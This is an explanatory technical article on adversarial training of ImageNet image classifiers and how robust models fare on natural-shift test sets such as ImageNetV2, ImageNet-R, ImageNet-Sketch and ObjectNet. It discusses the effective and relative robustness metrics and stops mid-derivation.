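# Adversarially robust image classifiers on renditions, sketches, reproduced test sets and transfer tasks

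## Adversarially trained classifiers and the test sets of natural images

An image classifier is a program, almost always a neural network, that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "goldfish" or "acoustic guitar". Adversarial training teaches a classifier to keep its answer the same under very small changes to the pixels, including the most damaging small changes that anyone could compute. Researchers devised it as a defence after finding, in about 2014, that a change too slight for a person to notice can make an otherwise accurate network misclassify a picture.

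Most differences between new pictures and a network's training pictures have nothing to do with attackers. Someone photographs a chair lying on its side in a bathroom, embroiders a lighthouse, or collects a new batch of holiday photographs. Researchers use the term natural distribution shift for a difference between training and test data that comes from unmodified images rather than computed edits. Most of the evidence on whether resistance to tiny computed changes also helps with natural shifts comes from classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes.

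*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gave adversarial training the form now in standard use. It took the existence of imperceptible attacks as a sign that networks were not learning the underlying concepts robustly. If adversarial training repairs that defect, it should help with more than attacks. However, it only shows the network images that lie a tiny distance from a training photograph, and a pencil sketch of a goldfish is very far in pixel values from a photograph of one. Theory alone does not settle whether adversarial training helps on such images, so this has to be measured.

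### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

To a network, a colour picture is a long list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). Write $x$ for that list and $y$ for the correct class. An adversarial example is a second picture $\hat{x}$ that lies very close to $x$ and that the network nevertheless assigns to the wrong class. "Very close" needs a measure of distance, and the usual ones are the Lp norms of the difference $\delta = \hat{x} - x$. Two of them matter here:

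$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

The L∞ norm of a perturbation δ is the largest change to any single pixel value, no matter how many others change. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and changed images, which combines the changes across the whole picture. An attack or a training run uses a fixed limit ε, called the perturbation budget, and allows only changes with $\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$.

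On ImageNet the usual budgets are ε = 4/255 for L∞ and ε = 3 for L2, with colour values scaled to run from 0 to 1. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the L∞ budget lets every value move up or down by four levels. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 150,528 colour values, and an L2 change of 3 spread evenly over them moves each by about two levels. The same L2 budget also allows three pixels to change from black to white, which far exceeds the L∞ budget. Moving every value by four levels gives an L2 distance of about 6, twice the L2 budget. Since neither budget contains the other, describing a model as "robust" is incomplete without the norm and ε.

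The omission has caused confusion. In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) describe two earlier benchmarks that gave conflicting results on whether transformers, a newer family of networks, resist attacks better than the older convolutional ones. They attribute the conflict to the benchmarks' different attack budgets.

### How adversarial training works

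Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to make the average loss small. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ is a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct class. Mądry and colleagues put a worst case inside the average:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of labelled images and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of permitted changes, for instance all δ with L∞ norm at most 4/255. The inner maximisation is a search for the permitted change that raises the loss most, which is the same problem as attacking the network. The outer minimisation is a search for weights that keep the loss low under that change.

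Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so training relies on an approximate search. The cheapest, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step: it computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each colour value and moves every value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the directions after each one:

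$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big).$$

The step size is α, and the projection Π moves any value that has strayed outside the budget back to the nearest permitted one. (The name comes from minimisation. Here the procedure climbs the loss, which amounts to descending its negative.)

On ImageNet, Liu and colleagues used ε = 4/255, three steps, and a step size of 2ε/3, or about 2.67 levels on the 255 scale. In a training photograph labelled "goldfish", for example, a single colour value might start at 100.

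1. The network processes the photograph, and backpropagation gives the slope of the loss with respect to every colour value. Suppose the slope for this one is positive. It moves up to 102.67, while all the other values take their own steps.
2. The slopes come out afresh for the altered picture. This one is still positive, so the value moves to 105.33. That is outside the permitted range of 96 to 104, and the projection puts it back to 104.
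3. The rest of the picture has changed by now, and the slope for this value may have changed sign. If it has, the value falls to 101.33.
4. The altered picture, with its label still "goldfish", takes the place of the original in an ordinary training update. The gradient is now with respect to the weights, and the weights shift so as to lower the loss on the altered picture.

The next batch of photographs goes through the same procedure against the updated network. For an L2 budget, the search follows the gradient itself, rescaled to a fixed length, instead of its signs, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation to length ε. With three search steps before each update, adversarial training needs roughly four forward and backward passes per update, where ordinary training needs one. Because of this extra computation, Liu and colleagues adversarially trained only some of the architectures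 in their benchmark.

The scheme depends on PGD finding perturbations that are close to the worst possible. Mądry and colleagues checked this on two small datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs in ten classes), by starting the search from 100,000 random points around a single image. The searches ended at many different perturbations, but the loss values were very similar, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. This is good evidence but not a proof. As they acknowledged, an isolated, much worse perturbation could exist where gradient methods rarely reach.

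If the inner maximum is small for a given image, no permitted change to that image can cause an error. This is a strong property, but it covers only changes in the set $\mathcal{S}$. The objective contains no term for drawings, odd camera angles or images from a second round of data collection, so any benefit on such images would be a by-product of what the network had to learn to satisfy the objective.

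### The cost in clean accuracy

Adversarially trained networks, or robust models, classify unaltered photographs less accurately than standard models, which are trained on ImageNet without any method aimed at robustness. In the 2023 benchmark by Liu and colleagues, a standard ResNet-50, the 50-layer convolutional network that the field usually tests, classified 75.9% of the ImageNet validation images correctly. The same architecture reached 66.1% after adversarial training at L∞ 4/255. For ConvNeXt-L, a much larger and more modern convolutional network, accuracy fell from 84.3% to 78.1%.

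The loss of accuracy depends on the training recipe as well as the architecture. Two robust ResNet-50s from other groups scored 64.2% and 62.9% in the same benchmark. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) reported a larger loss for another robust ResNet-50, also trained at L∞ 4/255. On 200 of the ImageNet classes, it misclassified 25.1% of the images, against 7.9% for the standard network. But the robust models withstand attacks up to the size used in their training. The Swin Transformer, the best architecture that Liu and colleagues trained, kept more than 60% accuracy under L∞ attacks of size 4/255.

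A robust model is several points less accurate than a standard one even on unshifted images, which complicates every comparison on shifted images. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) therefore proposed effective robustness, a model's accuracy on the shifted images beyond what its ordinary accuracy would predict.

### Four test sets of natural images

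The baseline for all four is the ImageNet validation set, which has 50,000 photographs, 50 per class. The original project gathered candidate images by searching the web, especially Flickr, and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to pick the correct ones. Their instructions were "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc.", a rule that matters for two of the test sets below.

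| Test set | Images | ImageNet classes covered | Source of the pictures | Intended difference from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 in each of three versions | 1,000 | Flickr | None |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 200 | Mainly Flickr | Medium and style |
| ImageNet-Sketch | About 50,000 | 1,000 | Google Images | Black-and-white sketches only |
| ObjectNet | 50,000, of which 18,574 fall in the shared classes | 113 (of its own 313) | New photographs from people's homes | Background, rotation and viewpoint |

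**ImageNetV2** was meant to provide new test images from the same distribution as the original ImageNet validation set. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built it for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* to test whether years of tuning against the same validation images had inflated the published accuracies. They collected Flickr pictures uploaded in a similar period to the originals and followed the documentation of the original searches. Mechanical Turk workers then saw grids of 48 candidates for a class, with a definition and a link to Wikipedia, and marked the ones that belonged. At least ten workers judged each image. Every grid also included some of the original validation images, so that the same workers judged old and new pictures together.

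An image's selection frequency is the fraction of workers who marked it. Recht and colleagues used it to draw three versions of the test set, each with ten images per class. They sampled MatchedFrequency so that the selection frequencies in each class followed those of the original validation images. Threshold0.7 contains images that at least 70% of the workers had marked, and TopImages contains those with the highest frequencies. The average frequency is 0.73 in MatchedFrequency, 0.85 in Threshold0.7 and 0.93 in TopImages, against 0.71 in the original validation set. MatchedFrequency is therefore the closest match, and it is the version people normally mean by "ImageNetV2". The classes, source, period and instructions are the same as for the original set. The remaining difference is unintended and can't be described exactly, but it most likely lies in the human judgements.

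**ImageNet-R** (the R is for renditions) consists of the kinds of images that the ImageNet instructions excluded. Hendrycks and colleagues searched Flickr for class names together with words such as "cartoon", "graffiti", "embroidery", "origami", "sculpture", "tattoo" and "toy". Mechanical Turk workers filtered the results using a modified version of the ImageNetV2 interface, and graduate students then checked the images by hand.

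ImageNet-R covers only 200 classes for practical reasons. Renditions of radiators, for example, are harder to find than renditions of strawberries. A few classes, such as triceratops, already consist largely of renditions in ImageNet. Using all 1,000 classes would also have required annotators to distinguish breeds as similar as Norwich and Norfolk terriers in cartoons. ImageNet-R images keep the object, its label and usually much of its shape, but material, colour and surface texture can change completely.

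**ImageNet-Sketch** contains only sketches but covers every ImageNet class. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) built it in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* to test a training method that discourages networks from relying on small local patches, such as a bit of fur, instead of the whole shape. They searched Google Images for "sketch of" plus the class name, restricted the results to black and white, took 100 images per class and deleted irrelevant or mistaken ones by hand. If a class had fewer than 50 images left, they added flipped and rotated copies to make up the difference. (The paper gives the total as exactly 50,000, but the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning software library, lists 50,889.) The sketches mostly keep the objects' outlines and proportions but lack colour and most of the natural texture.

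The flipped copies make it slightly less clear whether ImageNet-Sketch is a natural or a synthetic test set. Liu and colleagues class it as algorithmically synthesised, but nearly all of its images are drawings that people made and put online, so it fits the definition of a natural shift and belongs with the other three. More importantly, Hendrycks and colleagues included line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch in ImageNet-R, after removing mirrored duplicates, all-black images and one wrongly collected class, so the two tests are not fully independent.

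**ObjectNet** uses real photographs but varies how the objects are arranged in them. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) observed that people who post photographs online favour certain arrangements, so in datasets collected from the web, an object's class correlates with its background and pose. To remove this correlation, they commissioned new photographs. Workers at home received a description of an object, without an example picture, and a randomly chosen room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations. An animated box on the phone's screen showed how to turn the object, and the worker aligned the object with it before taking the picture.

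Barbu and colleagues kept 50,000 of 95,824 photographs from 5,982 workers for ObjectNet. A common fault was that workers who did not own the object had photographed a picture of it on a screen. The remaining objects are mostly central in the frame and rarely obscured, and in those respects the pictures are easier than ImageNet's. Barbu and colleagues also list limits of the method. It covers only indoor objects that a person can pick up and move, pose still depends partly on class because some objects are easier to turn than others, and certain classes tend to have certain colours. ObjectNet has no training set, and its terms forbid tuning any model on its images.

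An ImageNet classifier can be tested only on the 113 ObjectNet classes that are also in ImageNet. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) reports 18,574 images in these classes. It also argues that many ObjectNet photographs show a whole scene, whereas ImageNet models are meant to classify one isolated object, so the test measures both locating an object and recognising it. For both ObjectNet and ImageNet-R, a fair comparison needs the model's ImageNet accuracy on the same subset of classes, since a subset such as ObjectNet's 113 household objects may be easier or harder than the full thousand classes.

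All four differ in kind from synthetic corruption benchmarks such as ImageNet-C, which applies known operations, including added noise, blur and artificial fog, to existing validation images at five set strengths. With these benchmarks, the experimenter knows exactly what changed and can compare each image with its original. A picture of an origami goldfish has no such original, because it was not made by altering an ImageNet photograph.

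### Pretraining and transfer

The four test sets all keep ImageNet's labels, but what these networks have learned about images in general can also help with tasks that have other labels. Training on a large dataset such as ImageNet then serves as pretraining for a task with fewer images, such as telling apart bird species or aircraft models. In fixed-feature transfer, the pretrained network stays frozen and turns each new image into a list of numbers, called features, and only a linear classifier learns the new classes from these features. In full-network transfer, training on the new task updates all the weights.

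Unlike a classifier tested on ImageNet-Sketch, a transferred network is trained on labelled examples of the new task, so it needs only to supply features that make the task easy to learn. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) reported that adversarially robust models matched or beat standard ones across a suite of 12 classification tasks, even though they have lower clean ImageNet accuracy, which had been the usual guide to how well a network would transfer.

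## How robustness is separated from accuracy

Taori and colleagues argue that one classifier can be more robust than another even if it is less accurate on both ordinary and shifted test images. In their invented example, one classifier gets 80% of the ordinary images right and 75% of the shifted ones, while another gets 90% and 76%. They consider the first more robust because its accuracy falls by only 5 points under the shift, while the second's falls by 14.

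Ordinary accuracy confounds measurements of robustness. Networks that do better on ImageNet nearly always do better on shifted images too, so any change that improves a network in general will look like a gain in robustness. The opposite bias affects adversarial training, where a low score on shifted images may reflect only the loss of clean accuracy.

The usual drop in accuracy between test sets changes with a model's accuracy, so comparing drops does not separate robustness from accuracy. In the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, a standard ResNet-50 loses 12.6 points between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, and a standard ConvNeXt-L, which is more accurate, loses 10.1. A fair measure has to compare a model's drop with the usual drop at its level of accuracy.

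### Effective and relative robustness

Write $\mathrm{acc}_1(f)$ for the accuracy of a model $f$ on the ordinary test set and $\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$ for its accuracy on the shifted one. Let $\beta(x)$ be the shifted accuracy that one would expect from a standard model with ordinary accuracy $x$. Effective robustness is the difference between the actual and the expected score:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)).$$

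A model on the usual trend has ρ = 0. Relative robustness leaves the trend out. It compares a model $f'$ with the same model $f$ trained without the robustness method:

$$\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_2(f') - \mathrm{acc}_2(f).$$

Taori and colleagues require a useful method to make both numbers positive. One of their own models shows why a positive ρ is not enough. A ResNet-50 adversarially trained at L∞ 8/255 has an effective robustness of +1.35 points on ImageNetV2, but it classifies only 47.9% of the ImageNet validation images correctly. Its ImageNetV2 accuracy must be near 37%, compared with about 63% for the standard ResNet-50. The adversarially trained network loses less accuracy on ImageNetV2 than its low ImageNet accuracy would suggest, but the standard network is still the better choice for labeling new photographs.

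A positive τ with ρ near zero means that the method produced a better classifier overall, and accuracy on the shifted data rose along with standard accuracy. This gain is useful, but a larger network might have achieved it too. Few models in the 2020 collection had positive values of both ρ and τ, and none had large values of both. On neighbouring video frames, for instance, adversarially trained models mostly have a positive ρ but a negative τ.

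### Fitting the baseline

The whole method depends on β, which Taori and colleagues estimate separately for each shifted test set. They use only standard models, since including the methods under study would pull the baseline towards them. They then put both accuracies on a logit scale and fit a straight line. The logit of an accuracy $p$ is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer:

$$\mathrm{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \mathrm{logit}(\beta(x)) = w\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + b.$$

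The slope $w$ and intercept $b$ come from ordinary linear regression. On the logit scale, a rise in accuracy from 50% to 60% equals a rise from 90% to 93.1%, which matches the experience that the last few points are the hardest to gain.

The choice of scale seems to have little effect on how well the line fits. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) compared three scales for the line relating ImageNet accuracy to ImageNetV2 accuracy. R² (1 would be a perfect fit) was 0.984 with plain percentages, 0.996 with the logit, and 0.995 with the probit, a similar curve based on the normal distribution. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) uses the probit.

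For ObjectNet and ImageNet-R, Taori and colleagues compute ImageNet accuracy on only the classes each dataset shares with ImageNet. A standard ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy is about 92% on ImageNet-R's classes and about 76% on all 1,000. They also drew their main plots with accuracy on all 1,000 classes, and the conclusions stayed the same.

A single line fits some shifts much better than others. The r² is 1.00 for ImageNetV2 and 0.95 for ObjectNet, but 0.83 for YTBB-Robust, a small set of frames from YouTube videos whose categories match ImageNet's poorly. A straight line does not fit ImageNet-A, so Taori and colleagues had to fit its baseline in two pieces. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Models weaker than a ResNet-50 therefore score close to chance on it, while stronger models gain at least eight points on ImageNet-A for each extra point on ImageNet.

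Mania and Sra proved that accuracies fall on a line if the test sets are close in a certain sense and a weaker model is rarely right where a stronger one is wrong. Andreassen and colleagues tested this explanation. Standard networks largely met the second condition, since they tended to get the same images right and the same images wrong, but the models well above the line did not. Every standard model in the comparison misclassified the same 4.8% of the ImageNet test images, and the best of the models well above the line got 237 of them right, about a tenth. A large ρ can therefore mean that a network makes different mistakes, not just fewer. However, the models well above the line owed their ρ to pretraining on much larger datasets, so the result may not carry over to adversarial training.

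A model with zero effective robustness can still lose accuracy on a shifted test set. Every standard model scores lower on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, although people who labelled images from both sets were about equally accurate on each.

### A worked example

Liu and colleagues published enough numbers for a small illustration. We can draw the line through two standard networks and see where the paper's adversarially trained ResNet-50 falls relative to it.

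| Model | ImageNet | Logit | ImageNetV2 | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13, standard | 69.6% | 0.828 | 57.3% | 0.294 |
| ResNet-50, standard | 75.9% | 1.147 | 63.3% | 0.545 |
| ResNet-50, robust (L∞ 4/255) | 66.1% | 0.668 | 53.0% | 0.120 |

1. Between the two standard networks, the ImageNetV2 logit rises by 0.251 while the ImageNet logit rises by 0.319. The slope is 0.251/0.319, or 0.787.
2. The robust model's ImageNet logit is 0.16 below VGG13's. Multiplied by the slope, this lowers the expected ImageNetV2 logit by 0.126, from 0.294 to 0.168.
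3. A logit of 0.168 corresponds to an accuracy of 54.2%. The robust model scored 53.0%, so ρ is about −1 point.
4. The standard ResNet-50 scored 63.3%, so τ is −10.3 points.

Nearly all of the ten-point loss on the new photographs is thus what one would expect from any network that is this much weaker on ImageNet. The remaining point looks like a small extra penalty, but two networks are a thin basis for a line. With more of them, most of the penalty disappears:

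| Standard models behind the line | Expected ImageNetV2 accuracy | ρ of the robust ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| VGG13 and ResNet-50 | 54.2% | −1.2 |
| All 13 standard convolutional networks in the same benchmark | 53.3% | −0.3 |
| The line that Andreassen and colleagues published | 53.2% | −0.2 |

The two-model line is too flat because VGG13 lies slightly above the general trend and ResNet-50 slightly below it. The value of τ is −10.3 in every row because it does not involve a baseline.

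### The two main model collections

Most of what researchers know about robust models on natural shifts comes from two large collections of test results. The collections share some robust models but are useful for answering somewhat different questions.

In 2020, Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, producing about a billion predictions. The conditions include natural shifts, such as ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and video frames, and synthetic ones: 38 types of image corruption, a version of ImageNet repainted by a style-transfer program, and four PGD attacks. They added ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch later. The main text lists 78 standard models, 86 with some robustness method and 30 trained on much more data, which totals only 194. The appendix labels 88 models as standard, which accounts for the other ten.

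The 86 robustness methods include many that have nothing to do with attacks, such as training on blurred images. Seven networks had conventional adversarial training:

- three ResNet-50s from a public code library, with budgets of L2 3, L∞ 4/255 and L∞ 8/255
- a ResNet-50 from a cheaper scheme called "free" adversarial training
- three larger networks from Facebook, two of which have extra layers that remove noise from the internal features

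Six more ResNet-50s combined adversarial training with random noise. Nine networks used AdvProp, which adds adversarial images to the ordinary ones to raise clean accuracy.

The 2023 benchmark by Liu and colleagues is smaller, with 55 models and ten test sets, but it has a larger number of robust models and newer architectures. They adversarially trained 12 of the networks themselves, all at L∞ 4/255: four ResNets, three ConvNeXts and five transformers. Another seven robust models came from other groups, including the ResNet-152 with noise-removing layers. The benchmark also has a standard version of most of these architectures, which makes τ easy to calculate. The ten test sets include all four relevant here, although Liu and colleagues group ImageNetV2 with the unshifted ones.

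They mainly measure raw accuracy, and conclude from it that adversarial training makes a given architecture less robust on most natural shifts. This conclusion concerns τ, whereas Taori and colleagues start from ρ. A robust model can be less accurate under a shift than its standard version and still lie above the trend, so the two groups can describe the same result in opposite terms and both be right.

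Adversarial training lowers ResNet-50's average over all ten test sets in the 2023 benchmark from 34.1% to 30.2%. About three quarters of that drop comes from three sets: the ImageNet validation images, the same images with revised labels, and ImageNetV2. Most of the apparent loss of natural robustness is therefore the well-known loss of clean accuracy.

The benchmark reports ImageNet accuracy only over all 1,000 classes, so its numbers give a proper ρ for ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-Sketch but a rough one for ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, which cover only some of those classes.

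### Weak points of the metric

On ImageNetV2, an effective robustness within half a point of zero is best read as zero. Standard models do not lie exactly on the line fitted to them, and in the list that Taori and colleagues published for this test set, their effective robustness ranges from about −0.9 to +1.0 points. Sampling adds uncertainty. On 10,000 images, an accuracy near 53% has a 95% margin of about one point either way, although part of this error cancels when models are compared because they are all scored on the same images. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) notes that a positive ρ or τ does not by itself show a significant gain, and proposes judging it against the spread of the standard models around the line. For the 13 convolutional networks in the worked example, that spread is about 0.3 points near 53% accuracy, the same size as the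 robust model's shortfall.

**The line is based on few standard models at the accuracies typical of robust models.** Most adversarially trained ResNet-50s score between 58% and 66% on ImageNet, and hardly any modern standard network scores that low. In the 2020 list, the standard models in this range are mostly small networks such as SqueezeNet and ShuffleNet, and the lowest is AlexNet, from 2012, at 56.5%. The list has no standard model near the 47.9% scored by the ResNet-50 trained at L∞ 8/255. If the true trend bends at low accuracy, the deviation from a straight line will be wrongly counted for or against robust models.

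Two experiments suggest that the line holds for weak models on ImageNetV2. Taori and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on as little as one thirty-second of ImageNet, which made them much less accurate, and found that they stayed on the line. Andreassen and colleagues trained networks from scratch, measured their accuracy on ImageNet and ImageNetV2 after every pass through the data, and found no significant ρ at any stage. Neither experiment covered renditions, sketches or ObjectNet, where the robust models' distance from the line is more interesting and the baseline is noisier.

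The fine-tuning experiments in the same paper are a reason to be cautious about a positive ρ at low accuracy. Networks pretrained on Google's internal collection of 300 million images rose well above the ImageNetV2 line midway through training on ImageNet, then returned to it as their accuracy improved. Andreassen and colleagues tried several ways to keep the advantage, but none worked. A robust model's ρ might also shrink if someone restored its clean accuracy.

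**The standard and robust versions often differ in more than adversarial training.** The standard Wide-ResNet-50 in the 2023 benchmark gets 81.5% on ImageNet and 70.5% on ImageNetV2. The copy that Taori and colleagues tested gets 78.5% on ImageNet, which implies roughly 66% on ImageNetV2. The adversarially trained version in the 2023 benchmark gets 56.9% on ImageNetV2, so its τ is about −14 against the first standard network and about −9 against the second. Effective robustness is less sensitive than τ to such differences, because a better recipe for standard training mostly moves a network along the line.

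**The baseline depends on which models count as standard.** All 13 networks behind the 53.3% estimate are convolutional. The standard ViT-L in the same benchmark, a large transformer trained on ImageNet alone without any robustness method, gets 75.2% on ImageNet and 60.7% on ImageNetV2. Its ImageNetV2 accuracy is 2.4 points below the line fitted to the convolutional networks, several times the robust ResNet-50's shortfall. Adding such transformers to the fit would change both the line and the spread around it. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* uses different baseline models in different experiments. That is reasonable within each experiment, but it makes values of ρ from different papers not directly comparable.

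**Differences in test setup can be larger than the robustness effect being measured.** The ResNet-152 with noise-removing layers appears in both collections, with ImageNet accuracies of 65.3% and 65.4%. Taori and colleagues give it an effective robustness of +0.4 points on ImageNetV2. In the 2023 benchmark, it scores 49.0% on ImageNetV2, about 3.6 points below the line through the 13 convolutional networks. No plausible choice of baseline explains a four-point gap. The two groups more likely prepared the images differently, so any result for this network that comes from only one collection is somewhat suspect.

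**One ordinary test set may not be enough.** *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) later criticized relying on a single one. Nicholas Carlini and Ludwig Schmidt worked on both this paper and the 2020 one. The 2023 paper compared ordinary ImageNet classifiers with CLIP models, which learn from pictures and their captions, in this case from the YFCC photo collection. The CLIP models looked more robust on ImageNetV2 when ImageNet was the ordinary test, but the order reversed when the ordinary test set was drawn from YFCC. Each group looked robust when the ordinary test did not match its training data, because the mismatch lowered its ordinary accuracy and therefore its expected score.

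To correct this, they predict shifted accuracy from two ordinary accuracies, one for each training source, by fitting a plane instead of a line. The average effective robustness of the YFCC models over four shifts then fell from 2.6 points to 0.8. For models trained on LAION, another collection of captioned images, it fell from 6.0 to zero.

Shi and colleagues do not intend the plane to replace the line for models that share a training set, which covers most comparisons between standard and adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers. Adversarial training might still count as a change of training set, because it uses altered photographs while the ImageNet test uses unaltered ones, and their method assumes that training does not change the data much beyond basic augmentation. Their experiments did not include adversarially trained models. But a mismatch between training and test data should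 raise ρ on every shift, as it did for the YFCC models, which gained 1.7 points on ImageNetV2. The robust ResNet-50 of the worked example shows no such gain on ImageNetV2, so the mismatch is unlikely to explain a large ρ on renditions or sketches.

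## Reproduced test sets and neighbouring video frames

Every standard network does worse on ImageNetV2 than on the original test photographs, and adversarial training changes this very little. Robust models score about the same on ImageNetV2 as standard models with the same ImageNet accuracy.

### Robust models on the ImageNetV2 trend

Taori and colleagues list the effective robustness ρ (accuracy beyond what the standard trend predicts) of the networks in their 2020 collection. The values for six networks with conventional adversarial training are:

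| Adversarially trained network | ImageNet accuracy | ρ on ImageNetV2 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101 with noise-removing layers | 68.3% | −0.11 |
| ResNet-152 with noise-removing layers | 65.3% | +0.38 |
| ResNet-50, L∞ 4/255 | 62.4% | +0.53 |
| ResNet-152 without these layers | 62.3% | +0.58 |
| ResNet-50, "free" adversarial training | 60.5% | −0.03 |
| ResNet-50, L∞ 8/255 | 47.9% | +1.35 |

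Five of the six lie within 0.6 points of the line, which is less than the scatter of standard models around it. The six ResNet-50s that combine adversarial training with random noise range from −0.45 to +0.23.

The ResNet-50 trained at L∞ 8/255 stands out, but resistance to attack may not be the reason. In the same list, a ResNet-50 trained on motion-blurred pictures has a ρ of +1.49, and one trained only on pictures repainted by a style-transfer program has a ρ of +1.40. Both are slightly less resistant to attack than an ordinary ResNet-50. All three networks have lost a good deal of clean accuracy, but that doesn't fully explain their ρ values either, because one of the noise-trained robust networks gets only 44.3% on ImageNet and has a ρ of +0.20.

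Taori and colleagues also compared ρ under PGD attack with ρ on ImageNetV2 across all the non-standard models and found a correlation of only −0.05. This is weaker evidence against a relationship than it looks, because ρ on ImageNetV2 ranges from about −1.4 to +2.1. With so little spread, noise could hide a modest effect, though not a large one.

The 2023 benchmark by Liu and colleagues covers larger and newer networks. Ten of its eleven robust convolutional models lie between 0.6 points below and 0.1 points above the line through its 13 standard convolutional networks. Models with similar ImageNet accuracy can also be compared directly. An adversarially trained ConvNeXt-S gets 76.1% on ImageNet and 63.8% on ImageNetV2, while a standard ResNet-50 gets 75.9% and 63.3%. An adversarially trained ConvNeXt-L gets 78.1% and 66.2%, while a standard ResNet-152 gets 78.2% and 66.9%. Many standard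 models have accuracies in this range, so the baseline is well supported here.

The eleventh model, the ResNet-152 with noise-removing layers, scores 49.0% on ImageNetV2, well below the line, and the cause is unknown. The layers are an unlikely cause, since the same network lies close to the line in the 2020 collection. A general difference in how the two groups prepared their images is also unlikely, because it should have displaced the other ten robust models too. Both groups used the MatchedFrequency version of the test set, so a difference in version is not the cause. The 2023 evaluation may have had a fault specific to this network, such as a colour scaling that did not suit it, but such a fault should also have lowered the network's ImageNet accuracy, on which the two groups agree.

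AdvProp, which also trains on ordinary images, may do slightly better than conventional adversarial training, but any effect is tiny. Taori and colleagues list several sizes of EfficientNet, a family of convolutional networks, with and without AdvProp. ρ is 0.1 to 0.6 points higher with AdvProp for sizes B3 to B7, but lower for B1 and B2.

### What makes the new photographs harder

The drop on ImageNetV2 is most likely caused by the way Mechanical Turk workers' judgements determined which images were included. Recht and colleagues drew three versions of the test set from one pool of candidate images. The versions were designed to differ only in selection frequency, the share of workers who accepted an image. Compared with the original validation set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on MatchedFrequency, 3.2 points lower on Threshold0.7 and 2.1 points higher on TopImages.

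But MatchedFrequency matches the original images in selection frequency, so selection frequency seems unable to explain the 11.8 points. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) argued in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the match was less close than it appeared. Each frequency is estimated from a small number of workers. If one pool of images is better than the other, matching them on these noisy estimates leaves a hidden difference in quality.

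As an invented example, suppose that 90% of workers would accept a "clear" picture and 50% would accept a "doubtful" one. Suppose also that 80% of the original ImageNet images are clear, because they have already passed one round of filtering, compared with only 40% of the images in the fresh pool from Flickr.

1. Ten workers judge each image. A clear picture has a 5.7% chance of getting exactly seven votes, and a doubtful picture has an 11.7% chance.
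2. Among the original images with seven votes, about 66% are clear. If every worker in the world voted on them, their average selection frequency would be 0.76.
3. Among the Flickr images with seven votes, only about 25% are clear, and the average would be 0.60.

A dataset builder would treat the two groups as equivalent because both have a measured frequency of 0.7, but the new pictures are actually more doubtful. After correcting for this bias, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that only 3.6 (± 1.5) points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

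People do about equally well on both sets, which fits this account less well. Whatever makes the new pictures harder must therefore affect networks more than it affects careful human labellers.

If ImageNetV2 differs from the original test set mostly in having a larger share of doubtful photographs, there is little reason to expect adversarial training to help. A new photograph of a teapot, half hidden and seen from above, is not a slightly altered copy of any training photograph. ρ would rise only if robust models were unusually good at doubtful photographs compared with typical ones, and the training objective does not reward that.

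Other methods have not done much better on ImageNetV2. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, from 2024, compared a baseline of 78 networks trained on ImageNet from scratch with 55 networks pretrained on other data and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. The largest of the 55 had a billion parameters and was pretrained on two billion captioned images. The highest ρ any of them reached on ImageNetV2 was 1.80 points. In the 2020 collection, the most accurate network trained on extra data still lost 7.5 points between the two test sets, compared with the 8.6 predicted by the trend.

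*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* explains this with a simple linear classifier. Suppose that the training inputs vary only within some subspace $W_{\mathrm{ref}}$ of all possible inputs. Gradient descent that starts from weights $w_{\mathrm{init}}$ then ends at

$$\hat{w} = w^{*}_{\mathrm{ref}} + \mathrm{proj}_{W_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\perp}}\, w_{\mathrm{init}}.$$

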